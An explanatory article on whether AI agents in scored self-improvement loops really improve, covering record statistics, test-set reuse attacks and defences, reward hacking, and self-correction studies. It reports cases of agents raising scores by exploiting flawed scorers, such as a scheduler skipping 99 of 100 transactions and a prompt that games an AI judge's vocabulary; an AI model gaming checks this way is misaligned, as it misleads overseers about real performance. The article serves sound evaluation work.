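# Repeated self-improvement on a single task: whether AI agents can keep beating their own scores

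## What it means for an agent to beat its own score

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and acting again. Many tasks people give to agents come with a score, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a trained model. On such a task, an agent can make an attempt, receive a score, change something and try again, sometimes hundreds of times without a person stepping in.

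These loops drew wide attention in March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. A score can rise because the agent is getting steadily better, because of a lucky measurement, or because the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring program. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

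### The loop, step by step

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a working program that sorts lists of numbers and asks for a faster one. The engineer's program is the baseline. A scoring script checks that the output is in the right order and then measures speed, in millions of numbers per second. In each round the agent edits the code, and the script runs the edited program and returns a score. If the score beats the best one so far, the loop keeps the new version and the agent builds on it in the next round. Otherwise the loop discards the edit.

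Every complete program that the script runs and scores is an attempt. The score that the agent receives is the visible score, and the best visible score so far is the record. With invented numbers, the first rounds might go like this:

| Attempt | Change | Visible score | Decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 4.0 | | 4.0 |
| 1 | Use a different sorting method | 5.1 | Keep | 5.1 |
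| 2 | Split the work over four processor cores | None (output out of order) | Discard | 5.1 |
| 3 | Treat very short lists separately | 5.6 | Keep | 5.6 |
| 4 | Change how the program divides long lists | 4.8 | Discard | 5.6 |
| 5 | Group numbers by their digits first | 9.2 | Keep | 9.2 |

Real runs discard far more. In Karpathy's experiment fewer than three changes in a hundred proved useful.

Careful experiments end by measuring a hidden score, which is the agent's result on data it has never seen. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets up 18 machine learning research tasks, each with a working codebase as the baseline and a limit of 100 scored steps. During the run, the agent sees only its results on one set of data. When the steps run out, the framework takes the version with the best visible score and measures it once on the unseen data.

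### What can change between rounds

In the sorting example, only the solution changes, but an agent's notes can change too. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built a search system that regularly prompts the model to write up to 200 words on what it has tried so far, and includes these notes in every later prompt. For the sorting task, a note might record that splitting the work over several cores scrambled the order.

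An agent can also revise its harness, the code around the language model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. For instance, it might add a tool that shows which line of a program takes the most time. Finally, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can change. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material and trains on it. The retrained model's performance is the reward used to teach the model to write better material.

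The difference matters once the task is over. A faster sorting program leaves the agent as it was, but better notes, a better harness or better weights can carry over to the next task. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count a revised output as lasting improvement of the agent only if the revision also changes something the agent will use again.

The engineer decides what the agent may edit, and this choice can affect the outcome in ways that are hard to predict. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) gave a model two prediction tasks from Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. The editable program was a single function in one version and a set of smaller functions in the other. On the first task, the best of five runs beat 86.6% of the leaderboard with the smaller functions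 and 72.7% with the single function. On the second task, the single function did better, with 75.6% against 54.6%. The two versions had almost identical average accuracy on the first task, so the large gap there came from the best runs, which people tend to report.

### Kinds of feedback

The simplest feedback is one number. If the score drops from 5.6 to 4.8, the agent can infer that its edit slowed the program down, but not why. Test results are more specific, since they can show, for example, that a program fails only on lists with repeated numbers. An error log may show which line crashed. A written critique, from a person or a language model, can even suggest the next change, but it is more likely to be wrong than a measured running time.

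Xu and colleagues measured how much detailed feedback helps a model that writes programs for contest problems and revises them after each test. When the model saw error messages and results for each test case, it fully repaired a partly failing program in the next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% without them. Although repairs were faster with the detailed feedback, the final scores of the two versions did not differ detectably.

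Giving an agent more feedback before each revision does not always help. Nie and colleagues had a model write programs that play Atari video games, and let it revise them after either a single move or a longer stretch of play. Each approach worked better in four of the eight games. The longer stretch worked better in Space Invaders, for example, perhaps because the effect of a move there often shows only later.

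### Search patterns

Agents also differ in which earlier attempt they build on. In a single chain, each attempt edits the one before it, even if that one was bad. In greedy search, also called hill-climbing, each attempt edits the best one so far, as in the table above. A tree or population keeps many attempts, so the agent can go back to any of them or combine several. Evolutionary search, for example, stores past programs in an archive and shows some of them to the model as material for new ones.

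Greedy search can discard a failed attempt that might have led to the best result. Attempt 2 in the example failed, but a version that used four cores correctly could have been the fastest sorting program. A greedy agent drops the attempt, whereas an agent that searches a tree can return to it and fix the fault.

Elaborate search patterns have shown little advantage over simple ones. Zou and colleagues ran six research agents on their 18 tasks with the same language model, and measured each gain on the hidden data as a share of the range between the worst and best possible results. The best tree search averaged 0.193 and a plain greedy agent 0.192, while another tree search with a stronger mathematical basis came last. The greedy agent tended to do well where small edits often helped, and broader searches where improvements were rare. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026)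 compared greedy search, a rule that balances promising attempts against neglected ones, and fully independent attempts, giving each 24 hours. The largest gap between any two was 2.71 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.44 to 6.60, which includes zero.

### Why the record never falls

Whatever the pattern, published curves usually show the record. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, write it as a running maximum. If f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on are the visible scores of successive attempts, the record after t attempts is

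M(t) = max{f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₜ)}.

After one more attempt, the record is M(t+1) = max{M(t), f(xₜ₊₁)}, which is at least M(t). In the sorting example, the visible score dropped from 5.6 to 4.8 at attempt 4, but the record stayed at 5.6. The record could not fall even if the agent made random edits or every attempt were worse than the last. A record curve that never falls is therefore no evidence that the agent is capable, and noise in the scores is enough to make the curve rise now and then.

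Researchers often repeat a run with different seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, and report the best result. That result cannot fall as they add seeds, and some methods gain more from extra seeds than others. Oved and colleagues compared three search methods on a task about planning data transfers and found that the method ranked last with one seed ranked first with forty.

A scoring error can also produce a record that valid programs are unlikely to beat for the rest of the run. Another of their tasks was to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly, but the scoring program did not check that all 100 were there. One method found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. That program scored about four times the previous record. This is reward hacking, which is raising the score in ways that do not serve its purpose.

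### Five questions for every case

A claim that an agent has improved on its own work can thus mean several different things. Five questions help to separate them.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the record rise? | The visible scores of the run | The record went from 4.0 to 9.2 |
| 2. Is the solution better when measured afresh? | Hidden scores for the baseline and the final solution | Time both programs again, on new lists |
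| 3. Did feedback cause the gain? | A comparison with independent tries on the same budget | Request new programs from scratch until the same money is gone, and keep the fastest |
| 4. Does the gain transfer? | Scores on tasks that played no part in the search | Apply the same ideas to a program that sorts text |
| 5. Is the improved agent better at making further improvements? | The earlier and later agent, each improving the same starting point on the same budget | Give both versions of the agent the same slow program |

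Studies often meet only the first items in this list. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to choose it. The true share may be lower, since it was 45% in a random sample that human coders checked. Only 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and tested each outcome, so most of the reported gains could be partly due to one lucky run.

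Testing whether feedback helps requires comparing the self-improvement loop with a method that uses no feedback. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes the simplest such method, which is to ask a language model for many separate programs, test them all and take the best. Researchers call this best-of-N. If best-of-N does as well as the loop, then the loop's gain came from having many tries, and the agent learned nothing useful from its scores.

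A fair comparison must also decide whether to give both sides equal numbers of samples or equal numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gave both sides the same number of samples on a language model training task, and the search that built on earlier results pulled ahead after its first round. But an attempt that builds on earlier programs uses more tokens, because its prompt includes those programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one attempt in an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as one independent try. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it led by 23 to 28%. These margins may be somewhat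 low, since the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended.

Feedback can still be useful. Xu and colleagues also held tokens equal, on 40 programming contest problems. Short chains that revised one program using its test results scored 133 points above best-of-N, although the chains tested only 54 programs per problem and best-of-N tested 96. An archive-based evolutionary search tested 27 and scored slightly below best-of-N. The two studies are reasonably consistent: test results help a model, but showing it a large archive uses up much of the budget. Chen and colleagues found equal-budget comparisons in only 37% of the 90 studies.

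Evidence of transfer can be simple. Karpathy applied the agent's 20 changes to a larger model, and Kahn reported that its training time improved by 11%. The agent had found improvements that weren't specific to the model it had worked on.

### Repeated and recursive improvement

Karpathy's agent improved the training of another, much smaller model over 700 experiments, but the agent itself did not change. Recursive self-improvement is a more ambitious idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In it, a system improves its own ability to improve, so each gain may help produce the next.

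Liu and colleagues give a notation that makes the difference visible. Let X be the thing that the loop changes and Φ the feedback. Let I be the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. Round k is then

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), Φ(k)].

If the improver I stays the same from round to round, the improvement is repeated, however far X rises. Recursive improvement requires that I changes and that the new I is better at improving agents. An agent that edits its own harness may meet the first condition but not the second, even if it becomes better at solving tasks.

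The score curve of a single run cannot show whether the improver is getting better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two starting systems that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later gain is 0.7 larger, although the two improvers are equally good. The opposite error is also possible, because gains shrink near the limit of a task even if the improver is getting better.

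A swap test checks whether a later improver is better than an earlier one by starting both from the same system with the same budget. MetaRSI passed such a test: its updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original, and after five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The gains per round shrank for both improvers, so progress did not accelerate even though the updated improver was better. A similar comparison was inconclusive for AIDE², the self-rewriting agent in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

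Few studies compare an earlier and a later improver under equal conditions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' later count, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of those offered some related comparison. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on a matched budget. The later improver did better in three, and the fourth had mixed results.

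## How a best score can rise without real improvement

Three things can raise an agent's best score without improving its solutions. Noise in the measurement can make an attempt look better than it is. Repeated use of the same test can lead the agent to solutions that fit that test specifically. A scoring program that checks only part of what the task requires can give a high score to a solution that fails at the task. A check that detects one of these causes can miss the other two.

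### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, each with a true quality of 70 points. The scores still vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, because running times fluctuate or training starts from random numbers. Although each score is right on average, the highest score overstates the true quality on average, because the top attempt is usually one with a large positive error. Statisticians also call this selection effect the winner's curse.

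If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best score of k equally good attempts is

true quality + σ · c(k).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and c(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use c(4) = 1.03 and c(16) = 1.77 to predict how far such loops overstate their gains. For 10 attempts, c(k) is 1.54, and for 100 it is 2.51. With σ = 2, the best of 10 scores therefore overstates true quality by about 3 points on average, and the best of 100 by about 5.

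The number of questions on a test with right and wrong answers limits how precisely it can measure a solution's accuracy. If a solution gets each question right with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 100, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The best of ten such solutions with independent errors would score about 58% on average, although each has a true accuracy of 50%. Making the test four times as long only halves the standard error. This kind of luck is easy to overlook when a program always gives the same answers, because it gets the same score on every rerun. The luck comes from which questions are on the test, so only new questions can reveal it.

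Public leaderboards also pick out the best of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. The two leaders had each solved 79.2%, and they estimate that selecting the top score inflated this figure by 0.9 points. That is half the standard error of a single score, about 1.8 points, because entries that solve mostly the same tasks share much of their error, and shared error does not affect which entry ranks first.

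In 2025 the top score on this test rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because luck had probably inflated the previous leader's score too, which partly cancels the inflation in the new leader's score. Even so, rises this small are weak evidence that the new leader was better. To check their estimates, the researchers picked leaders on one half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points across several benchmarks, and the researchers' correction reduced this error to 0.73.

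### How often luck sets a record

If all attempts are equally good and no two scores tie, each of the first n attempts is equally likely to have the highest score, so attempt n sets a record with a chance of 1/n. The first attempt always counts as a record, the second beats it half the time, and the third beats both one time in three. The expected number of records in n attempts is the sum of these chances:

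1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

If 100 attempts differ only by independent random noise, an average of about 5.2 will set a new record, counting the first. *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains that this average grows like ln n + 0.577 for n attempts, so ten times as many attempts add only about 2.3 records. Neither the size of the noise nor the shape of its distribution affects the result. Whether one attempt sets a record is also independent of whether earlier ones did, and *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) uses this to work out the spread. For 100 attempts the standard deviation is 1.9, so luck alone will typically produce between three and seven records.

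By the same reasoning, each of k attempts is equally likely to be the best if the agent is not improving. The chance that a later attempt beats the first is therefore 1 − 1/k, so 99% of 100-attempt runs would beat their first score without any improvement. The table shows the expected results for attempts with a true quality of 70 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Attempts | Expected best score | Expected number of records | Chance that the best is not the first |
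|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 73.1 | 2.9 | 90% |
| 100 | 75.0 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 76.5 | 7.5 | 99.9% |

A chart of the best scores would look like a learning curve, with quick gains at first and slower ones later. Ties change the record counts a little. *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) derives the counts for continuous scores and leaves rounded scores, which can tie, to separate work. If a loop accepts only strictly higher scores, ties make records rarer, and the counts in the table become upper limits.

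### What a lucky record does to the rest of the run

In real runs some attempts are better than others, so a high score partly reflects real quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 2. The variances are then 1 and 4, so a fifth of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality. The best of 10 attempts would score about 3.4 points above the average attempt, and about 0.7 of those points would come from higher quality.

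A lucky record is also harder for later attempts to beat, even when they are better. If the record stands at 75 but the solution is worth 70, an attempt worth 73 will beat it only 16% of the time, so the loop would usually discard a real gain of 3 points. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, although their experiments did not isolate it as a cause of lost improvements.

A loop can avoid lock-in by scoring the current solution and its proposed successor on new questions every round, but quality can then drift downwards. Suppose each edit lowers quality by 2 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. An edit will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and the average measured gain in those cases will be about 1 point. Over 100 rounds, the loop would accept about 16 harmful edits. The measured gains would add up to about 17 points, while real quality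 would fall by about 32.

This example is deliberately pessimistic, but harmful edits are common. When Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the previous version. Their main experiment, in which each loop reused one set of questions, showed no clear decline in quality.

### How test reuse can produce a high score from no knowledge

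Picking the best of many scores inflates the result slowly, as the table shows. Reusing a test can inflate it much faster, because an agent can combine what it learns from many scores. For example, a participant might know nothing about the subject of a test with n yes/no questions. They fill in k answer sheets by tossing coins, submit them all and learn the score of each. They flip every answer on any sheet that scores below half, which turns 49% into 51%. They then take a majority vote over the k sheets for each question and submit the resulting answers.

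The expected accuracy follows in two steps. Let S be the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones on a random sheet. S is a sum of n coin tosses worth +1 or −1, so for large n it is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √n. Flipping the bad sheets turns S into its absolute value |S|, which averages √(2n/π). Spread over n questions, each sheet's average advantage per question is

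√(2n/π) / n = √(2/(πn)).

For n = 4,000 this is 0.0126, so a sheet gets any given question right about 50.6% of the time.

The second step adds up the votes. On one question, count each right vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The total over k sheets has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the total is positive. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below z, this happens with probability

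Φ( k√(2/(πn)) / √k ) = Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ).

With 4,000 questions and 400 sheets, the result is Φ(0.252), or about 60%. With 4,000 sheets, it is 79%. The participant would still score 50% on new questions. Choosing the best of the 400 random sheets would give only about 52.3%, so most of the inflation comes from combining the scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015) ran a similar attack in *The Ladder*, using a simulated competition with 4,000 scored labels. Their attacker discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, which wastes half the information, so the formula gives about 57% for 400 sheets. When they evaluated the final sheet on 8,000 other labels, it did no better than chance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that tests with more than two possible answers are harder to exploit in this way.

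Reusing a test set can do harm even when nobody intends an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in both sets, a common way to build a predictor. With 500 variables, the predictor scored over 63% on the test set, although no predictor could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

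A self-improvement loop can raise its score without really improving if it keeps edits that happen to suit its test questions. In one task that Hu and Tang studied, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, loops that reused the same 16 questions raised their score on those questions by 12.5 points. Their accuracy on 600 hidden questions was 0.6 points lower than at the start, a difference well within the noise.

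### Two defences for a test that has to last

The simplest protection is to use a new test for every attempt, but that is rarely practical. Two methods from 2015 allow one test to be reused many times by limiting how much each answer reveals about it.

In the reusable holdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst has full access to a training set but can use the test set, or holdout, only through an algorithm. For each proposed model, the algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. It also adds noise to the threshold for "far apart".

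Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout, the algorithm will usually return 80%. If a model scores 90% in training and 79% on the holdout, the algorithm will return a score near 79%, which uses one unit of the budget. Once the budget is gone, the algorithm stops returning scores.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the true value, provided the holdout is large enough. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so the analyst can check a huge number of them as long as few overfit the training data. In the pure-noise simulation, the method prevented overfitting, and its answers were off by up to 4 points. The proof of the guarantee does not cover the simulation's settings, because it requires a higher threshold and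 more noise than the researchers chose.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, is simpler and needs no training set. It compares each submission's score with the participant's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

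The method works because clear improvements are rare. With a margin of 1 point, at most about 100 of them fit between 0 and 100%, which limits the number of possible feedback histories and therefore the number of submissions that could exploit them. By the record formula, only about 6.6 of the 400 equally good random answer sheets would set a record even without a margin, so the majority vote would lack nearly all the information it needs.

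The Ladder's guarantee is narrower than the reusable holdout's. It keeps the published best score close to the true score of the best submission so far, but it doesn't give accurate scores for the others. For k submissions and n test items, the error in the published best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the organiser publishes every score in full, the attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n). The difference is modest at 400 submissions, but it grows with further submissions because √k increases much faster than the logarithm.

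Later work found limits to the Ladder. The plain majority vote soon stops receiving feedback from it, but *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified version, the shifted majority attack, that does better. Participants can also open several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed to keep the error within a given bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

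An AI agent may need even less feedback than the Ladder gives. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents only one bit of feedback per attempt, showing whether it beat the record. For a classifier tested on 5,000 items, with 50 attempts and at most 7 records, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that the first record is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh within 4.7. Their research agents did about as well with this one bit as with full scores. This fits other researchers' findings that reusing a test in real competitions has usually done far less harm than the worst case allows.

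### When the score misses part of the purpose

The script in the sorting example checks that the output is in order, then measures speed. An empty list is always in order, so a program that throws away its input and returns an empty list would pass the check and run very fast. It would do the same on any new lists, because the problem is that the script measures the wrong thing, not that the program got lucky or was tested repeatedly on the same lists.

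To define reward hacking precisely, let V(a) be the visible reward of a solution a. This is the average score that the scoring program would give it over many fresh runs and fresh test items, so luck and test reuse play no part. Let R(a) be the true reward, which is how well the solution serves the intended purpose. A change from solution a to solution b is reward hacking if

V(b) > V(a) and R(b) ≤ R(a).

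The program that returns an empty list meets both conditions, since V rises sharply and R drops to zero. The two conditions miss changes that combine a real gain with an exploit. For those, it helps to compare the gap V − R before and after the change, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends when both rewards are on the same scale.

Researchers disagree about how bad the outcome must be to count as reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat hackability as a property of the scoring rule, not of any particular agent. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank any two strategies in opposite order. This standard is so strict that almost every imperfect score is hackable if an agent may choose among all strategies, including random mixtures.

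Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that the standard is too strict to be useful, and define reward hacking relative to a baseline instead. The visible and true rewards must be correlated under the baseline's ordinary behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the visible reward pushes the true reward below the baseline's. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, the visible reward is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but a system that optimised speed made journeys longer than the baseline did.

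A definition of reward hacking that requires real harm leaves out cases where the score rises and real performance stays the same. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt came to include the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as reward hacking, because nothing got worse, yet it would appear as a large improvement on a record curve. The definition above includes it, since R only has to stay the same.

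Honest but incomplete work is different, because the missing part is not what raises the score. Suppose attempt 5 in the sorting example, which groups numbers by their digits, handles only whole numbers and stops with an error message when given a decimal. If the test lists contain only whole numbers, the script will not detect this limitation. But most of the engineer's lists also contain only whole numbers, so the program is useful and R rises along with V.

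The engineer can tell the two cases apart by making the script also test decimals and compare the output with the input. The incomplete program then loses marks on decimals but keeps its speed on whole numbers, while the program that returns an empty list loses all its marks. Some cases are still borderline, such as a program that runs faster because it drops a safety check the engineer never mentioned. Whether that is reward hacking depends on how much the safety check mattered, so the engineer has to decide what R includes.

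An incomplete score can still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If it receives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If it receives a point only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, the score is safe as long as the rooms it leaves out matter no more in total than any single room it includes.

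### Which check detects which cause

Five checks are in common use, and none of them reliably detects all three causes.

| Check | Selection effect | Test reuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh seeds | Yes, if the luck came from random choices in the run | No | No |
| Hidden test | Yes | Yes | Only if it checks what the visible score misses |
| New tasks | Yes | Yes | Only if the exploit does not work there |
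| Equal-budget comparison | Partly, since both sides pick a best score | No | No |
| Removing components one at a time | Yes, for individual changes | Only with a hidden test | Can show which component to inspect |

Rerunning the baseline and the final solution with fresh seeds is often the check that takes the least compute. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, ten new runs of each solution give a standard error of 0.9 points for the difference between their averages. The original record must be excluded from the average because the loop selected it for being high.

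A hidden test covers more, but small ones are very imprecise. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of each solution on 64 new questions. On average, this removed the bias in the reported gains, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, still as large as many gains that loops report. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), most hidden tests had only four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. On the largest test, the visible score rose by 11.1 points and the hidden score by 10.5. The paper treats this as good evidence of a general gain, although the rise in the hidden score amounts to only two of 19 cases.

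A hidden test is also a reliable check only while nobody acts on its results. If an engineer runs the loop ten times and keeps the version with the best hidden score, the selection effect returns. If the hidden test uses the same faulty scoring program, the empty list will get the best score there too.

Trying a solution or method on new tasks tests whether it has become too specific to the original one. A gain that carries over is strong evidence against luck and test reuse. Failure to carry over is harder to interpret, because the solution may still be a real improvement on the task it was made for.

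Giving a self-improvement loop and a set of independent tries the same budget makes it less likely that the loop's lead is a selection effect. This works only if both make similar numbers of attempts, so that each has a similar chance of a lucky score. If the same budget covers 100 attempts by the loop and 600 independent tries, and chance alone varies scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, luck gives the best independent try an advantage of about 1.2 points on average. Comparing the best attempt from each side on a hidden test is safer.

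Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose evaluating the whole search procedure rather than one winning solution. Their measure is the average score on fresh data of whatever solution the procedure returns for a given budget. They also choose which budgets to compare in advance, because picking the most flattering budget afterwards is another form of selection.

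Engineers can test the changes a loop has accumulated by removing them one at a time, which researchers call ablation. If a final program contains 20 edits, the engineer removes one, measures the program's score over several runs, restores the edit and moves on to the next. If the score doesn't drop when an edit is removed, that edit was probably kept by luck, unless another edit does the same job. If removing one line cuts the score from thousands to 9.2, that line is worth examining closely.

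AI agents allow a further check that would be hard to do with people. Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the original solution in at most 128 tokens, but no access to the test. If the fresh agent could not match the original score, they suspected overfitting. In runs where they had encouraged agents to exploit the test data, the check flagged all 38 overfitted solutions and 6 of the 64 others. It works because the details of a particular test do not fit into a short description. A simple exploit of the scoring program, such as returning an empty list, would pass the check because it can be described in a few words.

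## Revising an answer with and without outside feedback

In the simplest self-improvement loop, a model answers a question and then revises its answer. Often no script scores the answer, so the model has to judge its own work. An experimenter with the answer key can still measure accuracy after each round, but this score is hidden from the model. When the experimenter tells the model whether it was right, the score becomes visible and the results change a great deal.

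### A model as its own critic

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), one language model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it using the critique. The model repeated the last two steps up to four times, and each rewriting prompt included all earlier answers and critiques. Across seven tasks and three models, the final answers scored about 20 points higher on average than the first ones.

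In one task, a model had to write text using up to 30 given concepts. The share of concepts covered rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one revision, then to 46.7% and 49.7% after the second and third. More specific critiques could also help. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with general ones and 0 with none.

Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 going only from 92.9% to 93.1% on school maths problems and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 74.8% to 75.0%. For 94% of the problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's critique was that everything looked good. The gain grew to more than 5 points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers.

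Some of the success elsewhere came from a weak first prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that the first prompt in the concepts task did not clearly ask for all the concepts, whereas the later prompts did. When they added this instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising those answers lowered coverage to 75.1%.

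### When the answer key decides when to stop

Some early studies reported large gains from revision on reasoning tests, but they stopped revising each answer once it matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this rule, allowing up to two revisions. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

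| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A short calculation shows why the stopping rule matters so much. Suppose a model first gets a share p of the questions right. Revision then corrects a share g of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones. The new accuracy is

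p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g,

which is higher than p only if (1 − p)g > ph. At 95.5%, GPT-4 has about 21 right answers for every wrong one. Its rate of correcting wrong answers would have to be 21 times its rate of spoiling right ones just to break even. Stopping at the first correct answer sets h to zero, so accuracy can no more fall than a record can.

Under that rule, even random guessing raises accuracy. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would find the right one half the time, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The measured result was 89.7%, so most of the apparent self-correction required no ability to find a mistake.

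The pattern also holds for Mistral-7B, a small open model. In *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Self-Refine method raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 33.7% to 37.9% with the stopping rule and lowered it to 21.2% without the rule.

The harm from revision depends partly on how the request is worded. GPT-3.5 was prompted to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. A more neutral prompt avoided most of the harm but did not improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, accuracy after two rounds was half a percentage point lower than at the start on both tests, a difference of one question out of 200 on each.

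Another comparison on GSM8K gave two methods nine responses per question. The first was a debate in which three copies of a model criticised one another's answers, and it reached 83.0%. The second took the most common of nine independent answers and reached 88.2%. The debate did beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but the extra tries can explain that gain without any useful criticism.

### Twenty rounds with several kinds of feedback

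Newer models revise better. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked on each question for 20 rounds, with all its earlier attempts and any feedback on them in the prompt. The model received either no feedback, its own critique, the results of running its code, or a statement of whether its answer was right. The table gives average scores on two sets of competition maths problems, AIME 2025 and OmniMath, and on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

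| Feedback | AIME 2025 | OmniMath | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| Model's own critique | 82.2% | 67.5% | 81.0% |
| Right or wrong | 89.1% | 79.6% | 99.5% |

The near-perfect result on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence of scientific reasoning. Each question has four options, so a model that rules out each wrong option it tries will reach the right one by its fourth attempt, even without any knowledge of science. Elimination cannot explain the 11-point gain on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model can use the signal there to keep its correct answers and rework the others.

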